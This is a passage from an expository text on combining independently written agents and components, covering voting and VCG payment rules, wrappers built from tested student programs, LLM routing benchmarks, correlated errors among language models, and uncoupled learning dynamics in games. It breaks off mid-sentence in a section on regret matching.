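*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) observes that anyone who combines several people's preferences gives up one of the conditions, usually without saying which. An arbiter loses much less by giving up some conditions than others. Dropping unanimity is of little use, because it allows rules such as a fixed order of actions that ignores the components. Dropping independence lets the arbiter divide each component's values by their range, but then an action nobody wants can change the outcome.

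It is reasonable to drop universality when the actions lie along a line. Suppose the components disagree only about the robot's speed, and each has a favourite speed and likes others less the further they are from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* calls such preferences single-peaked. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting then produces no cycles and, with an odd number of voters, selects the median voter's favourite. The arbiter needs no common unit, but it does need single-peaked preferences, and vacuum, patrol and dock have no natural order that would produce them.

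With only two actions, Arrow's theorem does not apply and a majority vote meets all his conditions. But it gives a component with little at stake the same weight as one with a lot at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a result by Brighouse and Fleurbaey that total utility is greatest when each vote is weighted in proportion to the voter's stake. To set those weights, the arbiter must compare losses across components, which is the original difficulty.

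Bhat, Isbell and Mateas preferred to give up non-dictatorship and argued for a "benevolent dictator", an arbiter with the final say. Simpkins and Isbell built one called Arbi-Q. Like Lin's Hierarchical Q-learning, it uses its own reward to learn which component to obey. It never compares the components' Q-values, so the units of those values do not matter.

Simpkins and Isbell tested Arbi-Q in a small grid world where a bunny has to find food and avoid a wolf. One component gained 1 for finding food and lost 0.1 at every step without any. The other lost 1 for meeting the wolf and gained 0.1 at every step without meeting it. They then multiplied the wolf component's rewards by ten, as if a different author had written it. An arbiter that added up Q-values settled at a lower score after this change, but Arbi-Q's score did not drop.

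Like Lin's method, this one needs a separately written reward. In this experiment the reward was 1 for food, 0 for meeting the wolf and 0.5 for any other step, and Simpkins and Isbell used the same score to judge the methods. The arbiter's table can also be large. The bunny, food and wolf can each be in 25 places, which makes 15,625 states, so with two components the arbiter needs 31,250 table entries. A single learner with four actions would need 62,500, so the arbiter's table is only half the size, and it would be no smaller if there were as many components as actions.

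Letting one component at a time control the agent has another drawback. Gupta, Anand and colleagues (2021), in *Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the predator in their version of the bunny world is almost always close behind. The bunny may die if the food component has control, because that component doesn't take the predator into account, but it collects no food if the predator component always has control. Their arbiter, GRACIAS, gives each component a weight between 0 and 1 in each state and chooses the action with the highest weighted sum of Q-values. It learns the weights from a reward for the whole agent.

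The same method would correct the household robot's choice after cleaning's values have grown to 40, 32 and 0. An unweighted sum gives 40 for vacuum and 38 for patrol, so the robot vacuums. With fire watch's weight at 1, any weight on cleaning below 0.75 makes it patrol again. The arbiter can find such a weight only if its reward penalizes fires heavily enough, so the tradeoff between dirt and fires depends on the owner's score.

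Gupta and colleagues compared the methods in the bunny world, a racetrack and the Atari game Qbert, with five training runs of each. When the components' rewards were on mismatched scales, plain addition settled on poor policies, and Arbi-Q learned slowly and ended below the best. GRACIAS did well in all three, and learned faster than a single learner that eventually reached similar results. They had chosen mismatched scales on which addition was known to do badly, so we can't tell from this comparison how often it fails. When they tested five sets of scales in the bunny world, addition did poorly on many of them. In Qbert it failed even with the best scales they found. They attributed this to addition giving a component the same importance in every state.

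### Exaggeration

So far the components have reported their values honestly, though in different units. But a black box can send any number its author chooses. If cleaning's author earns money whenever the robot vacuums, he can make it report a loss of 7 from patrolling instead of 2, which beats fire watch's 6. Fire watch's author can then raise its report to 8. Agreeing on a unit does not prevent this, because the arbiter cannot inspect a component to check its number.

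Humphrys called this kind of escalation among W-values an "arms race". W-learning prevents it only as long as every component runs the update he prescribed. He thought the remedy would have to be something like an economy, in which components have limited spending power and must choose what to spend it on. Chang and Kaushik (2020) took up the economic idea in *Decentralized reinforcement learning*, where learning components reach global decisions through local economic transactions.

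### The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule

The economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed a way to charge participants so that none of them can gain by misreporting alone. With the original two components, whose values are now amounts of some currency, it works as follows:

1. Each component reports its value for every action. Cleaning reports 10 for vacuum, 8 for patrol and 0 for dock, and fire watch reports 0, 6 and 5.
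2. The arbiter adds up the reports and carries out the action with the highest total. Patrol wins with 14, against 10 for vacuum and 5 for dock.
3. The arbiter charges each component for what its presence costs the others. Without fire watch, the robot would vacuum and cleaning would have 10. With fire watch, cleaning has 8, so fire watch pays 2. Without cleaning, the robot would patrol anyway, so cleaning pays nothing.

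If a* is the chosen action and v_j(a) is component *j*'s reported value for action *a*, then component *i* pays:

p_i = max_a Σ_{j≠i} v_j(a) − Σ_{j≠i} v_j(a*)

Suppose cleaning reports 15 for vacuuming instead of its true value, 10. Vacuuming now wins by 15 to 14. Fire watch would have had 6 without cleaning, but gets 0 when the robot vacuums, so cleaning must pay 6. Vacuuming is worth only 2 more to cleaning than patrolling, so cleaning pays 6 to gain 2.

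Fire watch cannot gain by understating its value either. If it reports 3 for patrol instead of 6, patrol still wins and fire watch still pays 2. If it reports 1, vacuum wins by 10 to 9, and fire watch pays nothing but also gets nothing. An honest report would have given it a net value of 6 − 2 = 4.

Truthful reporting is best in general because a component's report affects its payment only through the action chosen. After paying, component *i* is left with its true value for that action, plus the others' reported values for it, minus an amount that *i* cannot influence. It does best if the arbiter picks the action that maximises the sum of the first two terms, which the arbiter does when *i* reports the truth.

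This holds whatever the other components report, so a component needs no information about their goals, code or rationality. The arbiter doesn't need that information either, because it only adds up numbers and collects payments. But each component must recognise every action and know what it is worth. The rule gives components no reason to misstate their values, but it cannot correct values that are honestly wrong, such as Q-values that a component learned on the assumption that it would stay in control.

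A payment of 2 deters a component only if the component, or whoever programs it, would rather keep the 2. For a reinforcement learner, this means subtracting payments from its reward at a rate that somebody has to choose. The currency then provides a common unit, but it measures willingness to pay rather than need, so a rich owner with dirty carpets can outbid a poor one with a fire. If cleaning's owner really would pay four times as much for everything, vacuum wins by 40 to 38, cleaning pays 6 for a gain of 8, and the rule has worked as intended.

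The arbiter also can't simply return the payments to the components. If cleaning received fire watch's payment, it could report 13 for vacuum. Patrol would still win by 14 to 13, but fire watch's payment would rise from 2 to 5, and cleaning would collect the difference. The payments must go to someone outside the contest or be returned so that no component can influence the amount it receives. An arbiter that keeps the payments has an incentive to invent a rival's report to raise them. The components must also accept the arbiter's decision, which happens automatically if it controls their only body.

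Copies cause more serious trouble. Suppose cleaning's author enters four copies, each with the honest values, and vacuum beats patrol by 40 to 38. If the arbiter removed any one copy, the other three and fire watch would get a total of 30 from either action. Each copy therefore doesn't reduce the others' total, so the arbiter charges it nothing. The author gets a vacuum without any payment, whereas one honest entry would have led to a patrol.

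Two separate owners could do as well by agreeing on what to report. If two cleaning components each report 30 for vacuum, vacuum wins easily and would still win if the arbiter removed either one, so neither pays anything. The guarantee covers only a component that misreports alone, so the rule also requires the arbiter to know who owns each component and to prevent collusion. On an open network where anyone can register a new server, this may be harder than keeping honest accounts.

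### Choosing without payments

Many components have no currency, and an owner may not want to introduce one. The owner could have the components vote instead, but Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that hardly any voting rule makes honesty the best policy. Their theorem covers rules that always select a single action without using chance, where at least three actions can win and voters may rank the actions in any order. If no voter can ever gain by misreporting its ranking under such a rule, the rule is a dictatorship, meaning that the winner is always the same voter's favourite among the actions that can win.

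Under the Borda count, which gives an alternative more points the higher each voter ranks it, a voter can sometimes get an outcome she prefers by lying. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, fifteen voters rank four alternatives, and *z* beats *x* by 52 points to 51. One voter ranks them *y*, *x*, *z*, *w*. If she instead reports *x*, *y*, *w*, *z*, she adds a point to *x* and takes one from *z*, and *x* wins by 52 to 51. The encyclopedia uses the two sets of rankings to show a failure of independence, but they also show a gain from lying if her first ranking is her true one, since she then prefers *x* to *z*.

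To know that this lie would work, she must know how close the vote is. A component that knows nothing about the others' reports may not find a lie that helps it, but one that votes on thousands of decisions may learn such a lie by trial and error. The theorem guarantees that a helpful lie exists for some combination of rankings, but it does not establish how often such combinations arise.

Relaxing any of the theorem's assumptions suggests a way to keep reports honest. If only two actions are possible, components have no reason to lie in a majority vote. If preferences are single-peaked along a line, the arbiter can ask each component for its favourite speed and choose the median. A component whose favourite is above the median can then move the result only by reporting a speed below it, which makes the result worse for that component. The arbiter can also pick a component at random and obey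 it. No component gains by lying, because its report matters only when it has full control, but fire watch then gets its patrol only half the time. The theorem doesn't apply to the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule because payments restrict the possible preferences. Every component prefers to pay less for the same action.

### Trade between two owners

An owner with one robot can make its components take part and can cover any shortfall in the payments, but separate owners can refuse to take part. Suppose cleaning's owner has a right to the robot's time, and fire watch's owner wants to buy a patrol. Cleaning would lose 2 from the patrol and fire watch would gain 6, so the trade would produce a net gain of 4. If each side's figure is private, the buyer has a reason to understate its gain and the seller has a reason to overstate its loss.

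In this trade, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule makes honest reporting safe by separating what the buyer pays from what the seller receives. Fire watch pays 2, the lowest value it could have reported and still got the patrol. Cleaning receives 6, the highest cost it could have reported and still sold, so someone else has to supply the difference of 4.

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that a cleverer rule cannot remove this problem. Their theorem covers one buyer and one seller of a single item who care only about expected profit. Each knows only its own value for the item. The two values are independent and come from continuous ranges that overlap, so neither side can be sure a trade is worthwhile. If both sides take part voluntarily and nobody outside adds money, no procedure can produce every worthwhile trade and no others. This is true even if honesty has to be the most profitable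 choice only on average, given what each side expects of the other, rather than in every case.

The loss need not be large. If the buyer's value and the seller's cost are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 8, the best procedure completes a trade only when the value exceeds the cost by at least 2. It achieves 27/32, or about 84 percent, of the gains that full information would allow. The trade between fire watch and cleaning would go through because its gap is 4, but a trade with a gap of 1 would be lost.

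If the ranges do not overlap, the problem disappears. When both owners know that a patrol never costs cleaning more than 3 and is always worth at least 5 to fire watch, they can fix the price at 4 and trade every time, without reporting values that they could exaggerate.

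## Combining components by testing them from outside

An arbiter that compares losses or collects payments depends on numbers that the components report. A composer, the person or program that puts components together, can instead run each component on sample tasks and record how well it does. The composer then writes a wrapper that calls each component for the kinds of tasks it did best. The wrapper doesn't use the components' own values, so those values need no common unit, and a component's author gains nothing by exaggerating them.

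### When a wrapper helps

Suppose half the questions that reach a help desk call for arithmetic and half for translation. The composer tests two components on both kinds and finds these success rates:

| | Arithmetic | Translation | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| M2 | 70% | 80% | 75% |
| Wrapper | 90% | 80% | 85% |

The components are equally good overall, but the wrapper beats both by sending arithmetic to M1 and translation to M2. In general, if a fraction p_g of the tasks belongs to group *g*, and component *i* succeeds on a fraction s_i(g) of that group, the success rates are:

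best single component = max_i Σ_g p_g s_i(g)

wrapper = Σ_g p_g max_i s_i(g)

The wrapper does better unless one component is at least as good as the others in every group. If M2 got only 55 percent of the translations right, M1 would be better at both kinds of question, and the composer should use M1 alone. The composer also needs a way to tell which group a task belongs to before calling a component.

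A fallback works without groups. The wrapper calls the component with the best record and, if that component fails, the next one on the list. The wrapper has to detect the failure, which is easy if a component returns nothing or an illegal move but hard if it returns a plausible wrong answer.

### Ten programs for stacking blocks

O'Leary and Humphrys (2003), in *Building a hybrid Society of Mind using components from ten different authors*, tried two ways of combining components in the World-Wide-Mind. Ten computer science students had each written a program to stack labelled blocks in order by moving them between columns. O'Leary and Humphrys ran every program ten times on each of three versions of the task: three blocks and three columns, fifteen blocks and five columns, and five blocks and fifteen columns.

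Overall, the programs passed 62 percent of the tests. Three passed 97 percent, four passed a third or fewer, and none passed every test. Some failures came from coding errors and others from communication errors on the network.

The first combination was a fallback. It ranked the programs by their results, started with the best, program V, and moved to the next one whenever the current program failed. It passed every test, and program V was in control 97 percent of the time.

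The second combination built itself from a list of programs by running each one through the tests and saving an entry for every pass. Each entry recorded whether the world had free space at the start, whether more than three columns were free, and whether all the blocks were uncovered. To solve a new problem, the combination picked a random entry that matched the current state and ran its program until the program failed or the state no longer matched. Programs that had passed more tests had more entries, so it picked them more often.

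| | Tests passed | Moves, 3 blocks | Moves, 15 blocks | Moves, 5 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program V alone | 97% | 5.2 | 48.6 | 8.4 |
| Fixed order with fallback | 100% | 5.68 | 51.2 | 8.92 |
| Automatically built society | 100% | 9.84 | 200.3 | 13.23 |

The fallback made the system reliable but added a few moves. The automatic society was just as reliable but took about four times as many moves as program V on the fifteen-block task. Its entries recorded that a program had passed but not how many moves it had needed, so it could not select the quicker programs. That can't explain all the extra moves, because even the slowest program averaged only 67.4 moves on the fifteen-block tests it passed. The rest probably came from switching programs partway through, since one program may take apart a stack that another was building.

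### 505 programs for one animal

Stacking blocks is a single goal, so it leaves little room for specialists. In 1993, Toby Tyrrell wrote a simulated environment with many goals, which he used to compare methods of choosing actions. A virtual animal tries to mate as often as possible before it dies. To survive long enough, it has to eat, drink, keep clean, avoid predators and find its den at night. Some of the food and water is toxic, and the animal's senses are unreliable. At each step it chooses one of 35 actions.

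In *Constructing an animat mind using 505 sub-minds from 234 different authors*, O'Leary, Humphrys and Walshe (2004) put a version of this world online and assigned it to two undergraduate classes. Within about two months, 234 authors, mostly students, contributed 505 programs. The code stayed hidden, but a public scoreboard recorded each run's matings, lifespan, meals, poisonings and injuries, and how often the program had chosen each action. This was enough to infer a program's strategy. For example, the program with the best single run lived for about seven simulated days, slept through some chances to mate, and did not eat enough.

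O'Leary and colleagues used such profiles to build ten wrappers by hand. Most followed a good all-round program but switched to a specialist when it proposed an action in its speciality. One wrapper paired the undereating program with the program that ate the most, and followed the second only when it proposed eating. The best wrapper paired a long-lived program with one that pursued mating aggressively, and followed the second whenever it proposed courting or mating.

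This last wrapper averaged 3.70 matings per life. Another wrapper averaged 3.67, and the other eight ranged from 1.53 to 3.16. The best single program averaged 3.65, and the gap of 0.05 between it and the best wrapper could easily be chance, because the scoreboard held only 4,684 runs, or about nine per program. Tyrrell had tested each of his methods 1,650 times. His best method averaged 8.09 matings and a later one by Joanna Bryson averaged 9.12, though in versions of the world not identical to this one.

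The wrappers could make only limited use of a specialist because they had access to its actions but not its reasons. The purpose of a proposal to eat is clear, but a proposal to move north may be aimed at reaching food, a mate or the den. The wrappers therefore used the specialist's final action and ignored the steps leading to it. To fix this, one wrapper calculated the animal's most urgent need from its senses and gave full control to a specialist in that need, but it averaged only 2.46 matings. O'Leary and colleagues thought it kept interrupting programs partway through plans that the others could not continue.

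### A hybrid of four specialists

A later experiment in a simplified version of the same world had a clearer result. Mac Fhearaí, Walshe and Humphrys, in *Assembling Hybrid Minds*, started with more than 100 student programs and recorded the states each one met as well as its scores. They ranked the programs on separate measures, such as matings, average health and average thirst, and chose four specialists. Their wrapper applied these rules in order:

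1. If a mate is nearby, obey the mating specialist.
2. If thirst is above a threshold, obey the drinking specialist.
3. If health is below a threshold, obey the survival specialist.
4. Otherwise, obey the specialist in finding mates.

The wrapper reached 82 matings, against 74 for the best existing program, which was itself a wrapper around two others. But these figures are each program's best single run, so they depend on luck and the number of attempts. In his doctoral dissertation, Mac Fhearaí (2014) ran both programs 1,000 times. The wrapper averaged 47.95 matings and the existing program 41.53, with best runs of 78 and 74. A 15 percent advantage over that many runs is very unlikely to be due to chance. But single runs varied so much that the existing program would still win more than a third of one-run contests if scores were roughly normally distributed.

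Finding the right specialists and rules took a long period of trial and error. Mac Fhearaí then partly automated the choice of specialists by finding which recorded measures correlated most strongly with matings and picking a program that did well on each. The resulting hybrid of five specialists averaged 46.48 matings. He still had to write its rules by hand, and two other sets of rules for specialists chosen the same way did badly.

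The approach did not work in chess. A hybrid of four student programs, with a learned rule for choosing between them, survived for an average of 198.9 moves over five games, against 205.8 for the best single program. Mac Fhearaí suggested that the chess programs did not specialise and that some were better players than others overall. If so, no group of positions favours a weaker program, and a wrapper cannot improve play by calling one.

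### What the composer knew

The four specialists had no information about each other, but the composer knew what counted as success, what the numbers in the state and the actions meant, and how each program had performed. Writing the rule about a nearby mate, for example, required knowing which numbers in the state described mates and that mating was the goal.

The composer did not need the programs' code, and the people who wrote them did not have to do anything extra. O'Leary and colleagues considered W-learning for the animal world but pointed out that everyone who wrote a program would have had to understand and correctly implement the calculation of W-values.

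The programs' lack of information about each other still caused problems. If the wrapper keeps every program running, each may remember its rejected proposals as actions that the body performed. If the wrapper instead starts a program only when needed, that program won't remember earlier events.

### Routing between language models

Developers now use the same approach to choose between large language models from different companies. A router selects a model to answer each query, usually based on which models answered earlier queries correctly. It does not need access to the models' weights or any information about how they work.

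*The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 routing methods on five sets of test questions. The top five methods differed by only 0.22 percentage points on average. A simple method that finds similar past queries and copies what worked for them was among the leaders. But even the best versions scored 10.6 to 29.4 points below a perfect router, which picks a model that answers correctly whenever there is one. Lucky answers explained little of this gap. On one set of questions, about 93 percent of the gap remained when the researchers judged each model by the majority of ten attempts.

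They concluded that routers mostly learn which models are good in general, not which model will answer a particular query correctly. Between 53 and 81 percent of the shortfall came from queries that only a few models answered correctly. Using ten times as much training data, along with larger and better-trained query encoders, raised the accuracy of eight routers by only 1.24 points on average.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMRouterBench*, found a similar pattern in a pool of 20 small models. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists the average scores:

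| How the model is chosen | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 48.79 |
| Best single model for everything | 68.01 |
| Best router | 71.94 |
| Best model for each dataset, picked in hindsight | 73.10 |
| A correct model for each question, picked in hindsight | 91.64 |

The best router did slightly worse than picking one model per dataset, so it may have done little more than distinguish mathematics from programming or medicine. In a second pool, of 13 larger models from eight providers, the best routers were up to 4 percent more accurate than GPT-5, the strongest model in the pool, or matched it at up to 31.7 percent lower cost. The automatic router from OpenRouter, a commercial service, scored 24.7 percent below GPT-5, although it chose from its own, larger set of models.

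A simple lookup table may capture most of the gain available from routing questions among models. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, Lee (2026) gave 294 questions in three languages to 14 models from seven companies. He ran everything twice and counted an answer only if the model was right both times. The best single model got 245 right for $7.69 per run. A fixed table that assigned each kind of question to a model got 262 right for $3.33. The table's advantage is probably somewhat overstated, because Lee used the same questions to choose its entries and to score it.

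### Untested states and changed components

A test record covers only the situations the tests included. A component that fails on 10 percent of tasks will still pass 30 random tests in a row about 4 percent of the time, so a perfect record does not rule out a serious weakness. If all the tests come from one part of the problem, even thousands provide no direct evidence about the rest.

Combining components also puts them in new situations. A program tested alone meets only the states that its own actions lead to. In a wrapper, another program may leave it in a state it would never have reached alone, such as halfway through the other program's plan. The composer therefore has to test the combination as well as its parts, and there may be far too many combinations to try. The 505 animal programs form 127,260 pairs. O'Leary and colleagues reported that one run of a wrapper could take more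 than an hour and a half. At that rate, running every pair once, one after another, would take almost 22 years.

The record also goes out of date if an owner replaces the program behind an address without telling anyone. Regular retesting can reveal a large change, but small ones are hard to see. On 100 random tasks, a component with a true success rate of 90 percent will usually score between 84 and 96 percent, so a drop to 85 percent could easily go unnoticed. Between Lee's two runs with identical settings, 5.37 percent of the individual scores changed, so a few different answers are not enough to show that an owner has changed the model.

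### Failures that coincide

A backup component helps only if it succeeds on tasks where the first component fails. Suppose each component fails on 10 percent of tasks. If their failures are independent, both fail on 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent, of tasks. Out of 1,000 tasks, the first component fails on 100, and the backup succeeds on 90 of those.

If the failures are correlated, the backup rescues fewer. For two components with the same failure rate *p*, and a correlation ρ that is 0 when failures are independent and 1 when they always coincide:

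P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p) = 0.01 + 0.09ρ

If the two components' failures have a correlation of 0.5, both fail on 5.5 percent of tasks, so the backup succeeds on only 45 of the 100 tasks that the other component fails. Each component still fails on 100 tasks out of 1,000, so testing them on separate sets of tasks would not reveal the correlation. The composer has to test both on the same tasks.

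Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. In one of its datasets, 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and more accurate models made more similar errors even after the study accounted for their developers. A composer who picks the best model from each of several companies may therefore get less variety than expected.

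Models with different names can also be very similar. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

Comparing components' answers is also a less useful check when they make the same mistakes. If two components disagree, at least one is wrong, but the comparison cannot reveal an error when both give the same wrong answer. In the example above, independent components that choose among three wrong options at random would give the same wrong answer on about 0.33 percent of tasks. With a failure correlation of 0.5 and 60 percent agreement when both are wrong, they would do so on 3.3 percent.

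Averaging numerical answers has the same problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o (an older OpenAI model), Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. If the three models' errors vary equally, averaging the forecasts reduces the variance of the error by only about 15 percent, compared with two thirds if the errors were independent. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction. But the paper cites earlier work in which the correlations for human forecasters typically ranged from only 0.1 to 0.3.

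### When there is no score

All these methods need some measure of success. Researchers could count matings or moves in the student experiments, and they had answer keys for the routing studies. Many real tasks have no comparable measure. If a component gives advice about a pension, for example, it may take decades to find out whether the advice was good.

A composer without test scores for its components might ask several of them and accept the majority's answer, but shared errors limit this method too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested a majority vote among 15 models. The vote was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

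At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but this is weak evidence that a router could have selected nearly all the correct answers. If each question had four options, 15 models guessing at random would include at least one right answer 98.7 percent of the time.

The composer could instead ask another language model to mark the answers. Kim and colleagues tested this by using the strongest model from each of several developers as a judge. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same developer, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they had made the same mistake. They underrated more accurate models because a judge that gets a question wrong cannot give credit for the right answer. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each judge against known correct answers for every model it marks, so the composer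 still needs some questions with known answers.

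## Learning to coordinate from one's own rewards

Agents with separate bodies usually have no arbiter or wrapper to coordinate them. Each chooses its own actions, and if it meets the same agents repeatedly, it can adjust its choices based on the rewards it receives. In some games, this is enough for black-box agents to coordinate without any information about each other's goals.

### Matching by trial and error

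Suppose two robots share ten radio channels and can exchange data only when both use the same one. In each round, each picks a channel, and both receive a reward of 1 if the channels match and 0 if they don't. Neither robot sees which channel the other picked. Each keeps its channel after a reward of 1, and otherwise picks again at random from all ten.

Whatever channel one robot draws, the other draws the same one with probability 1/10, so they take ten rounds on average to match. With *k* channels the average is *k* rounds, and the chance that they still haven't matched after *t* rounds is (1 − 1/k)^t. With ten channels, they have a 90 percent chance of matching within 22 rounds. Once they match, both stay on that channel.

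Learning is unusually easy in this game because a robot that receives a reward of 1 can tell that it can't do better, and since both robots receive the same reward, that the other can't either. In most games, an agent that receives 1 can't tell whether another action would have earned 2, and one agent may be doing as well as it can while its partner is not.

The method also depends on how the other robot behaves. If the other robot always uses channel 4, the learner still finds it after ten rounds on average. But if the other robot moves up one channel every round, the learner loses each match in the next round. The robots' designers don't need to know each other's goals, but each has to assume something about how the other robot reacts.

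*Self-stabilizing uncoupled dynamics* (Jaggard, Lutz and colleagues, 2014) studies a general form of this rule. An agent keeps its action if that action was a best reply to what the others just did, and otherwise picks uniformly at random from all its actions. To apply the rule in an arbitrary game, an agent has to know its own payoff for every combination of actions and see what the others did.

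### Uncoupled and completely uncoupled rules

Game theorists classify learning rules by the information they use. A rule is uncoupled if it does not depend on the other players' payoff functions, though it may use the player's own payoff function and everyone's observed actions. Hart and Mas-Colell introduced this condition in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2003), arguing that it is much easier to observe what other players do than why they do it.

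The radio robots' rule is completely uncoupled, which means that each player uses only its own past actions and the rewards that followed them. A player with such a rule may not know its own payoff function or even how many other players there are (Talebi, 2013, *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays*).

Black-box agents can use any uncoupled rule if they can see each other's actions but not each other's goals. If they can't see the actions either, they need a completely uncoupled one.

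### Three players who must differ

Hart and Mas-Colell asked whether some uncoupled rule could lead players to a Nash equilibrium in every game. They proved that a large class of rules cannot, even when each game has only one equilibrium. One of their proofs uses a game that James Jordan introduced in 1993. Three players stand in a circle, and each chooses L or R. A player earns something only if its choice differs from that of the next player:

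| Player *i*'s payoff | Next player chooses L | Next player chooses R |
|---|---|---|
| Player *i* chooses L | 0 | a_i |
| Player *i* chooses R | 1 | 0 |

The number a_i is close to 1 and belongs to player *i*'s payoffs alone. With two choices, three players in a circle can't all differ from the next one, so the game has no equilibrium without randomisation. At the only equilibrium, every player randomises, which it has no reason to do unless L and R earn it the same on average. If the next player chooses L with probability x_{i+1}, this requires:

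a_i (1 − x_{i+1}) = x_{i+1}, and so x_{i+1} = a_i / (1 + a_i)

Player 2's equilibrium probability of L is 0.5 if a_1 is 1 and 0.6 if a_1 is 1.5, although player 2's own payoffs are the same in both cases. The probability player 2 must reach depends on player 1's payoffs, which an uncoupled rule is not allowed to use.

Player 2 might still find the right probability by reacting to how the others play. The rest of the proof shows that such reactions can't make the equilibrium stable:

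1. When every a_i is 1, all three players choose L with probability 0.5 at equilibrium. A slight increase in a_1 moves player 2's equilibrium probability to, say, 0.51, and leaves the others at 0.5.
2. A rule that leads to equilibrium has to stop there. In the changed game, player 2 must therefore stay at 0.51 when the others are at 0.5.
3. Player 2 has the same payoffs in both games, so an uncoupled rule makes it behave the same way in both. In the original game, it must also stay at 0.51 when the others are at 0.5, and likewise at every other probability near 0.5.
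4. If a small disturbance pushes player 2 away from 0.5 in the original game, its own rule therefore does nothing to correct the displacement while the others are at 0.5. The same holds for players 1 and 3.

The Jacobian matrix is a three-by-three table that describes how fast each player's probability changes after a small displacement of each player. By step 4, its diagonal entries, which describe players' responses to their own displacements, are zero. The diagonal entries of a matrix always have the same sum as its eigenvalues, so the eigenvalues here sum to zero. Their real parts give the rates at which small disturbances grow or shrink. Not all disturbances can shrink, because that would require every real part to be negative, and the sum would then be negative too.

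The theorem has precise conditions:

- Time is continuous, and each player's strategy changes at a rate dx_i/dt = F_i(x; u_i), where *x* contains all the players' current strategies and u_i is player *i*'s payoff function.
- The rule is deterministic and has no memory of earlier play. F_i is also continuously differentiable, so the rate of change has no jumps or kinks.
- The rule has to work for a family of games that each have exactly one Nash equilibrium. The family includes games on all sides of a base game such as Jordan's, though these may be arbitrarily close to it.
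- In every game of the family, play must converge to the equilibrium from every starting point, and all eigenvalues there must have negative real parts.

No uncoupled rule meets all these conditions. The theorem doesn't assume that players try to increase their payoffs, so it also covers rules that sometimes sacrifice reward to explore. It holds even when players can see each other's exact probabilities, which real agents would have to estimate from actions.

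Aumann and Brandenburger's result that rational players are in equilibrium assumes that they know their own payoffs and each other's choices. Hart and Mas-Colell observe that converging to an equilibrium is harder than being in one.

Learning can converge in some special families of games. Roughgarden (2017), in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, describes natural learning processes that quickly approach an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. But a player who knows the game is zero-sum can work out the other's payoffs from its own, so restricting players to uncoupled rules withholds little information in this case.

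### Regret matching

A correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over joint actions in which no player, told only its own action, can expect to gain by switching to another. Players' choices can depend on each other, whereas in a Nash equilibrium they randomise independently.

Suppose a referee in the three-player game, with every a_i equal to 1, picks uniformly at random from the six joint actions in which the players don't all choose the same action. The referee tells each player only that player's own action. If a player is told L, three joint actions remain possible, and the next player chooses R in two of them. The player earns 2/3 on average by obeying and 1/3 by switching to R, so it obeys. All three players earn 2/3 on average, compared with 1/2 at the Nash equilibrium.

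In general, let ψ(s) be the probability of joint action *s*, and let s_−i be the part of it that the players other than *i* choose. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if, for every player *i* and every pair of its actions *j* and *k*:

Σ_{s: s_i = j} ψ(s) [u_i(k, s_−i) − u_i(s)] ≤ 0

Learners can approach this kind of equilibrium without a referee. Hart and Mas-Colell, in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, gave an uncoupled rule for it called regret matching. After *t* rounds, a player calculates how much more it would have earned per round if it had played *k* every time it played *j*, with the others' actions unchanged:

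D(j, k) = (1/t) Σ_{rounds with s_i = j} [u_i(k, s_−i) − u_i(s)]

The player's regret R(j, k) is the larger of D(j, k) and zero. If its latest action was *j*, it switches to each other action *k* with probability R(j, k)/μ and otherwise repeats *j*. The constant μ is large enough that the player always has some chance of repeating its action.

For example, take an agent with two actions, payoffs between 0 and 1, and μ = 3. In 100 rounds it has played A 60 times, including the last round, and B would have earned 12 more in total in those 60 rounds. Its regret is 12/100 = 0.12, so it switches to B with probability 0.12/3 = 0.04.

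Hart and Mas-Colell proved that if every player uses this rule, the frequencies of the joint actions converge with probability 1 to the set of correlated equilibria. The frequencies need not converge to a single equilibrium, and the players' current behavior may keep changing. Talebi ran the rule in matching pennies, where one player earns a reward when the two choices match and the other earns one when they differ. The frequencies over windows of 200 rounds kept fluctuating.

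Without some chance of repeating an action, agents may never coordinate. Suppose two agents have to match on A or B but start with different actions. If each always switches when it has regret, they swap actions, fail to match, and swap again forever. If each sometimes repeats its action instead, one will eventually stay while the other switches, and they will match.

Hart and Mas-Colell explain that learners can reach a correlated equilibrium without a referee because the history of play, which every player observes, serves the same purpose. *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* gives a completely uncoupled version of their procedure, in which no player knows its own payoff function or how many others there are. Each player uses the rounds in which it chose action *k* to estimate what *k* would have earned, adjusting for how likely it was to choose each action. The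 paper shows that any distribution on which the frequencies of play settle is then a correlated equilibrium.

### Low regret against any opponent

The convergence theorem for regret matching assumes that all players use the rule. If only one does, opponents who know the rule can keep its regrets from disappearing. Hart and Mas-Colell removed this weakness with a more elaborate rule. The player calculates the same regrets but chooses each action *j* with a probability q(j) that satisfies:

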